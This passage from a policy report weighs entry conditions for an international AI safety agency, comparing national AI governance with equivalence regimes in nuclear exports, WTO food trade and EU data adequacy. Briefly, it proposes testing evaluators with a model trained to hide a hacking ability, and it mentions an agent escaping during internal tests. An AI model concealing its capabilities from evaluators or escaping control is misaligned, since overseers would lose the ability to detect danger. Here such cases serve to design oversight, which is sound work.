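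The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that offers no service to the public. An agent that escapes during a company's own tests could do serious harm without reaching a customer. Chinese developers release many models for anyone to download, and a government that later suspends a service cannot recall the copies. Foreign governments also cannot easily check how strictly Chinese officials carry out the assessments, because the authorities publish lists of approved services but few test results.

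These gaps would justify asking China for more before admitting it to an agency that shares details of dangerous models. But the six draft conditions would require the wrong changes. China could meet all six without any compulsory testing of whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could do so by giving one institute the right title, signing testing agreements, having companies publish frameworks, copying California's threshold and incident law, and hiring private auditors to repeat the content tests.

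### Countries without a frontier developer

India meets the first condition, at least on paper. Its government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, organised as a network of universities and other research centres. It is unclear whether the institute's staff could examine a frontier model, and no Indian company trains one. The government's November 2025 AI guidelines rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

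India requires more incident reporting than the table might suggest. Since 2022, organisations have had to report listed cyber incidents, explicitly including attacks on AI systems, to the national computer emergency team within six hours. California usually allows 15 days. India's list is narrower, though, because it may not cover a model that causes harm without being attacked. Indian officials could probably close this gap by extending the list, without setting up a separate system.

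Kenya would fail for a more basic reason if the third condition required companies in the state to have published safety frameworks, because it has no frontier developers. It would fail even though no Kenyan company is training a dangerous model in secret. If the condition instead required all of a state's frontier developers to publish frameworks, Kenya would pass automatically. Neither result would show how safely Kenya is governed. The same difficulty affects testing agreements and audits, which need a developer to test or audit.

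A country with no frontier developer, such as Kenya, could still be the source of serious AI risks. A foreign developer might rent a data centre there, or criminals might use a downloaded model to attack a hospital abroad. An agency would want to know whether Kenyan officials could detect such an event, order the data centre to stop and warn other governments. Kenya's cybercrime law requires operators to report attacks on their systems within 24 hours. Its government has also belonged to the safety institutes' network from the start, so the existing AI bodies have not required members to have a frontier developer.

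Many more countries resemble Kenya than resemble Britain. If the agency applied the six conditions strictly, it would exclude most countries because they have no companies to regulate. It could exempt these states, but unless it set them other conditions, it would admit them without any check.

### The power to stop a release

The six conditions also leave out the power to stop a dangerous model. A government might have an excellent institute, published frameworks and prompt incident reports, and still be unable to stop a company from releasing a model that government testers have found can design a biological weapon. Founders who draft from their own practice are likely to overlook this otherwise obvious requirement, because neither the United States nor Britain has a law written for that purpose.

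The EU and China do have such powers. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service. Officials might not use these powers in time, however, particularly against a leading national company. Either founder could pass an emergency law, and an American developer might well hold back a model if government testers warned it. But relying on the developer's restraint would leave the government dependent on its cooperation when the government most needs to be able to act without it.

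The Governor of California has proposed giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If California enacts the proposals, it will move closer to the European and Chinese position on this point. An entry standard that the founders had already based on earlier American practice would then lack one of the safeguards California had decided it needed.

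### An assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that promotes international cooperation on internet policy, has tried to compare countries' preparation for frontier AI risks more broadly. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led its November report. The writing group came from Chinese universities and institutes and from the Conference. Contributors included Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Baidu, and foreign bodies such as the British Standards Institution.

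The assessment covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. It includes the United States, Britain, China and India, but not Kenya, and it counts EU law for France, Germany and Italy. The researchers looked for public evidence in six areas:

- laws and government organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring and emergency response
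- responsibility for agents, open models and supply chains
- international cooperation and training

These areas contain 22 indicators, which draw on 130 yes-or-no questions. Each country receives a grade from S, the highest, to D on every indicator. The World Internet Conference treats S and A as evidence of "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives some of the results most relevant to entry terms.

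| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Developing and updating AI standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Responding to and learning from incidents | Around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
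| Controlling the deployment of AI | About a fifth |

High-income countries did better overall, while the other two income groups had similar results. The three poorer countries are too few to show what is typical of low-income states. Countries have found it easier to write standards than to control deployment or learn about accidents. An entry condition that required only a national AI standard would therefore admit many countries that lack the more practical safeguards.

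The report warns readers not to treat the assessment as a ranking or a judgement of any country's capacity. It gives no overall country scores, and its findings do not extend to countries outside the sample. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that publishes little may score worse than it deserves. An AI agency that used the grades as an admission test would ignore all these cautions.

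The method has a clear advantage over the six draft conditions because its indicators for carrying out a rule required evidence of action, such as an investigation, an emergency exercise or an order to suspend a product. A country could not earn those marks with a statute alone, so it had less to gain from copying rules without enforcing them. The report also defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed compute threshold.

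Even so, some indicators favour particular institutions, most clearly the one on tracking AI systems. A country with no scheme for registering or filing AI systems cannot score above C, even if its officials audit every frontier developer and catch dangerous behaviour, whereas one with a public register needs only a record of an audit or inspection to earn an A. China has run a filing system for algorithms since 2022, so it already does something this indicator rewards. The indicator's sources also include registers of the AI that government departments use, which both the United States and Britain keep. Such a register may earn a country marks even though it contains almost no information about what private developers are training.

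The preference is weaker in the indicator on deployment control. Countries can reach an A through approval or filing, or through required safety measures and published test records. Both routes also require a way to stop a system and a case in which the authorities have used it. Similarly, the top grade on government coordination requires a national safety institute or its equivalent, but an A does not. The top grade for international participation requires a country to have hosted an AI governance conference since 2024, so Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park would not count. Hosting a conference is a poor sign of safety, though it is a fair sign of diplomatic interest.

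General cybersecurity and data-protection rules do not count either, unless they specifically address AI. This stops governments from claiming that every old computer law covers frontier models, but it also favours countries that write a separate AI law over those that handle the same accidents through existing systems. China's general incident rule would not count, so the Chinese writing group did not simply choose tests that suited China. Other indicators give credit for published red-team results and transparency reports, which are common practice among American developers.

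Another Chinese index shows how much the choice of indicators can affect a country's rank. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), based at Fudan University in Shanghai, placed China second to the United States among 40 economies. The index gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, and counts the supply of freely downloadable models and digital aid to poorer countries. China ranked first on inclusiveness. Measuring who benefits from AI is reasonable, but a downloadable model that helps a developing country can also help an attacker, and its developer cannot withdraw it. An agency concerned with dangerous models might therefore count its release against the country it came from.

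## Conditions that accept different ways of reaching the same result

A country that fails a condition requiring a particular arrangement may still achieve what the condition is meant to secure. Equivalence means accepting that a different arrangement achieves the same result as the founders' own. Governments have tried this with nuclear technology, food and personal data, and have found equivalence much harder to apply than to write down.

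### Joint inspections instead of the Additional Protocol

Enrichment and reprocessing plants produce reactor fuel but can also produce material for bombs. Until 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines asked members only to "exercise restraint" when they exported the technology. In 2003 it emerged that a smuggling ring had supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. President George W. Bush then urged the group to ban sales to any country without such plants. Hibbs (2011) reports in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* that nearly all the other members objected. In 2008 the United States agreed to negotiate conditions of sale instead.

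The Additional Protocol was an obvious condition to propose because it gives IAEA inspectors access to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. But Argentina and Brazil had not signed one, and each could block the text as a member of the group. Under their 1991 agreements, a joint agency sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants and works alongside the IAEA.

Under a compromise the members reached in June 2011, a supplier should sell the technology only to a country that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol or that, "pending this", is carrying out appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA. These may include a regional arrangement that the IAEA's Board has approved. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains the same wording.

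The Brazilian government described its regional agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the Additional Protocol. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich argue in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that the NSG never treated the two as equal. Mutual inspections make it harder to divert material from a known plant, but they do little to find a secret one, and finding secret plants is the main purpose of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA could therefore conclude only that the two countries' declared material had stayed in peaceful use.

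The regional arrangement thus fails a strict test of equivalence, and the words "pending this" make it temporary. The members had some reason to accept it anyway, since both countries already had the technology and years of joint inspections had raised no problems. But each supplier decides for itself whether to sell, and Hibbs thought it unlikely that any would sell to Argentina or Brazil. Jonas and colleagues leave open whether the group would accept a similar arrangement from countries without that history. The members wrote the exception to fit two of their own, so even a flexible rule can codify existing practice.

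### Food and product rules at the World Trade Organization

Trade law gives applicants a stronger claim. Article 4 of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires an importing government to accept a different foreign measure as equivalent if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that it achieves the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporting country must also give the importer's inspectors reasonable access.

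In a decision reprinted by the WTO (2021), the committee that oversees the agreement explained how this should work. The importer should state the purpose of its rule, identify the risk and supply the risk assessment on which the rule is based. It should normally respond within six months and should not ask again for information it already has from earlier trade. The exporter provides scientific evidence, and a developing country can ask for help in preparing it.

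Few countries have benefited. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only 36 decisions recognising equivalence since 1995. They attribute the low number mainly to the burden of proof, because an importer can refuse until the exporter has proved its case, and the two may disagree about what counts as proof. The count doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, but nearly a tenth of the trade concerns governments raise in the committee involve equivalence.

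The US refusal of Chinese poultry is well documented. *China-U.S. Poultry Dispute* (Johnson and Becker, 2010) reports that the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule in April 2006 allowing imports of certain poultry products processed in China, but Congress then barred it from spending money to carry out the rule. A statement accompanying the 2009 ban cited very serious concerns about contaminated Chinese food, according to Japan's trade ministry (METI, 2011).

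China challenged the 2009 ban at the WTO and won in 2010, after the ban had expired. According to Gruszczynski's *United States* (2010), the panel held that equivalence decisions must also obey the agreement's other rules, including the requirement for a scientific risk assessment. The panel also found that the ban discriminated against China and had unjustifiably delayed the department's approval procedure. The National Provisioner's *People's Republic of China Equivalency Audit Report Is Available* describes a later audit that found China's slaughter inspections met the criteria. In 2019, thirteen years after its first rule, the department allowed imports of chickens slaughtered in China.

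The clearest ruling on whether countries can require the same methods or only the same results came under the WTO's general trade rules. American law restricted imports of shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. At first the United States in effect required those countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. After losing a case in 1998, it accepted any programme "comparable in effectiveness". Malaysia objected that the new guidelines did not provide for conditions in Malaysia, but the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, upheld them in 2001. It saw "an important difference" between requiring essentially the same programme and requiring a comparably effective one, as quoted by IATP, an American agriculture and trade institute.

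The WTO Appellate Body also expected the United States to make comparable efforts to negotiate with all the exporting countries, since it had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The talks did not have to succeed, because requiring agreement would have given every other country a veto over the American measure. Founders of an AI body could reasonably accept the same duty to negotiate with applicants.

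The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers most other product rules, requires less of governments. Article 2.7 requires them only to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules that fulfil the objectives of their own rules. Article 2.8 requires them to specify performance instead of design wherever appropriate, in effect a preference for functional conditions.

Indonesia lost an Article 2.8 claim against an American ban on flavoured cigarettes, and Malaysia lost one against EU limits on fuel made from palm oil. Both did better with claims of unequal treatment. Third World Network explains that the American ban exempted menthol cigarettes made in the United States. The EU let palm oil producers avoid its limits by certifying that their fuel carried a low risk of pushing farming into forests. But a WTO panel found defects in the certification's design and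 operation, and faulted the EU for not reviewing its data on time. An alternative route therefore has little value unless applicants can use it.

### Foreign data protection after *Schrems*

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the European Commission can decide which countries do. In 2000 it approved transfers to American companies that promised to follow privacy principles known as Safe Harbour. In 2013, after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes, Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner rejected the complaint, partly because the European Commission had approved Safe Harbour.

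In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the European Commission's approval of Safe Harbour because the Commission had not found that American law and commitments actually ensured adequate protection. The Commission later summarised the test as requiring foreign protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, not identical. A country can use other means if they work in practice. The Court also held that national authorities must be free to examine complaints about data protection in an approved country, although only the Court can annul a Commission decision. It told the Commission to check periodically whether its approvals were still justified.

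The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which took effect in August 2016. The Court annulled that too in July 2020, mainly because American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no adequate legal remedy. In 2022 President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and a new body to review complaints. The Commission approved a third scheme in 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in 2025. The American changes closely addressed the Court's objections, which is good evidence that an equivalence test can constrain even a very powerful country.

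### What a fair test needs

| | Nuclear technology | Food | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | Peaceful use of the exports | The importer's chosen level of protection | Protection essentially equivalent to the EU's |
| Evidence | Safeguards agreements and inspection record | Scientific data and access for inspectors | Foreign law and practice |
| Who decides | Each supplier | The importing government | The European Commission |
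| Outside review | None under the guidelines | A WTO panel | The EU's Court |

Applicants need a stated objective because they can't prove that they provide enough protection without knowing how much is enough. They must also be able to afford to collect the evidence.

Whoever judges whether an applicant's method achieves the same result should have little to gain from refusing it. Importing governments rarely meet this condition, because their own farmers compete with the applicant's, and neither do states with their own AI companies. Written reasons for a refusal let the applicant correct a fault and let a reviewer see whether there was one. For example, the WTO panel that examined the American ban on Chinese poultry could check whether the ban rested on a risk assessment.

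The WTO and EU reviews correct different mistakes. Exporters use WTO panels to challenge refusals, whereas Schrems challenged an approval. An AI agency would need to hear both kinds of complaint, because a government that is wrongly rejected will readily complain, but the people most at risk when one is wrongly admitted may not be represented. Review also needs a working tribunal. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can delay the outcome indefinitely by appealing.

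### Three AI conditions rewritten

An AI agency could rewrite three of the conditions based on American or British practice as follows.

| Founders' form | Functional condition | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has an AI safety institute | Qualified people independent of the developer can examine any frontier model before release, and officials can stop the release if they find a listed danger | A recent evaluation, the legal power to stop a release, and success in finding a dangerous ability hidden in a test model |
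| Safety law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety duties cover every model that could seriously help someone cause a listed harm, such as a biological attack, whatever its training compute | Test results for the country's most capable models, and proof that the law covers each dangerous one |
| Developers publish safety frameworks | Every frontier developer sets written limits in advance, and someone outside the company can read them in full, check compliance and act on a breach | The full framework, a record of a completed check, and an account of what officials did about any breach |

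The most useful evidence for the first condition is whether the applicant's testers can find a hidden ability in a model. The agency could train a model to conceal, say, the ability to break into computer networks, and ask the testers to examine it. Renaming an office would not be enough to pass, but the testers could come from the EU's AI Office, a network of Indian universities or a Chinese state laboratory. One success would not prove that they could find every danger, so the agency would need several different test models.

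A country without a frontier developer, such as Kenya, could share a team with its neighbours, much as Argentina and Brazil share inspectors. It would have to show that the team would come when needed and that local officials could stop a dangerous training run in a rented data centre.

For the compute condition, suppose five of a country's models have a listed ability, but only two took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that relies on that threshold alone covers 40% of these dangerous models. A threshold of 10²⁵ might cover four of them, and a power to designate models by ability could add the fifth. Lawmakers would still need a compute threshold for duties that apply before training, and they might keep a low one after training in case ability tests miss something.

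To satisfy the third condition, a company that publishes its framework would also need an auditor or official with access to its internal records, because readers often can't tell whether a company keeps its promises. Filing the framework privately with a regulator would be acceptable if the regulator could show that it had read the document and checked what the company did.

China's content tests would probably still fall short, but the rewritten conditions would give it a reason to add tests for dangerous abilities.

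### Testing the founders on the same day

Independent reviewers should assess the founders and the first applicants against the conditions on the same day, and publish the results together. Old assessments are a poor substitute because practice can deteriorate quickly. For example, the United States stopped enforcing its company ownership rule against American companies a year after the FATF raised the country's rating.

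There are partial precedents. The Basel Committee calculated how its own members' banks would fare before it set the 8% capital ratio. Britain helped write the EU's current data protection law, but after leaving the EU it had to pass the law's adequacy test as an outsider, which it did in 2021. The European Commission does not apply that test to the remaining members, although several run large surveillance programmes. EU law binds them directly, but it leaves much of national security to their governments.

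A related difficulty in food law is that an importer's declared level of protection may be higher than its own rules achieve. Suppose the ferry founders aim for 0.5 deaths per million journeys but achieve 0.8, and an applicant achieves 0.7. The founders could refuse the applicant for missing the target, even though its ferries are safer than theirs. Delev and Greaves Siew argue that an exporter should only have to match what the importer's own measures achieve. The WTO committee took a similar view and said an importer should deal separately with any gap between what its rules achieve and its target.

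For AI, the founders' own performance may not be good enough to serve as the benchmark. The United States and Britain would probably both fail the first rewritten condition, which requires the power to stop a release. If they tested themselves, they might be tempted to delete the condition, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group left the Additional Protocol out of its 2001 factors partly because some members had not ratified it. It would be better to give founders and applicants the same deadline to comply. Until a founder met the condition, it should not be able to vote against an applicant for failing it, though the reviewers could still report the applicant's failure.

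### A fixed date for review

The nuclear guidelines require members to review the arrangements for enrichment exports every five years, beginning in 2013, to take account of new technology and commercial practices. Five years between reviews would be far too long for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, five years later developers could reach that ability with 1/243 of the original compute. An AI agency would need to review its thresholds at least once a year.

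A date alone does not guarantee a change, since under a consensus rule one member can keep an outdated threshold in force. The EU dealt with a similar problem by giving its 2021 approval of British data protection an expiry date. It extended the approval briefly and then renewed it in December 2025, again for a limited period. An AI agency could likewise make its compute threshold expire unless members renewed it. The duty to cover every dangerous model should remain in force after the threshold expires, with reviewers setting a temporary one. Otherwise, one member could remove a useful safeguard by blocking renewal.

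### Discretion, cost and weak safeguards

Terms such as "comparable in effectiveness" could restore the discretion that a written standard was meant to limit. The nuclear rule supports this objection. Turkey and other members opposed a draft under which suppliers would judge whether a buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting enrichment technology. The group deleted these words but let each supplier consider any relevant factors "at their national discretion", and Hibbs concluded that the substance had not changed.

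The phrase "essentially equivalent" is no more precise, but the EU's Court of Justice clarified it by explaining that surveillance must have limits and that people need a legal remedy. The *Schrems* judgments therefore answer the objection where a strong outside reviewer exists. Governments are unlikely to give an AI agency a court this powerful. Published decisions from technical reviewers would help, particularly if members needed a large majority and written reasons to overrule them, but would restrain members less than a court would.

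The time and work needed to judge equivalence are a harder problem, and the examples do not solve it. The poultry approval took thirteen years, far longer than an AI model stays at the frontier. Reusing existing information, as the WTO committee advises, would save some work. American officials could not inspect every chicken, so they audited China's inspection system as a whole. An AI agency could similarly assess a state's testers and spot-check only a few commercial models.

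Access to those models would still be sensitive because, unlike a slaughterhouse inspector, a reviewer with a model's files could copy the whole thing. Reviewers could run their tests on the developer's computers and leave without the files, although the results might still reveal weaknesses to a rival government. If a state refused even this, the agency might have to fall back on form conditions, provided that the errors of a poorly informed review would be more harmful than those of form conditions.

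States with weak safeguards might also persuade an AI agency to admit them. The food cases suggest the opposite problem, since exporters have to prove their claims and rarely win recognition. The data cases are more worrying because the Commission twice approved American arrangements that the Court later found inadequate, and the first lasted fifteen years. The applicant was a rich country with a lot of trade at stake, so the agency should be at least as wary of powerful applicants as of poor ones.

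The Court could correct these mistakes only because Schrems was able to complain. An AI agency should likewise let researchers and other outsiders submit evidence against a state it has already admitted. It could also withhold sensitive details about dangerous models until a new member's testers had found hidden abilities in two separate exercises. A state would find it difficult to meet that requirement by persuasion.
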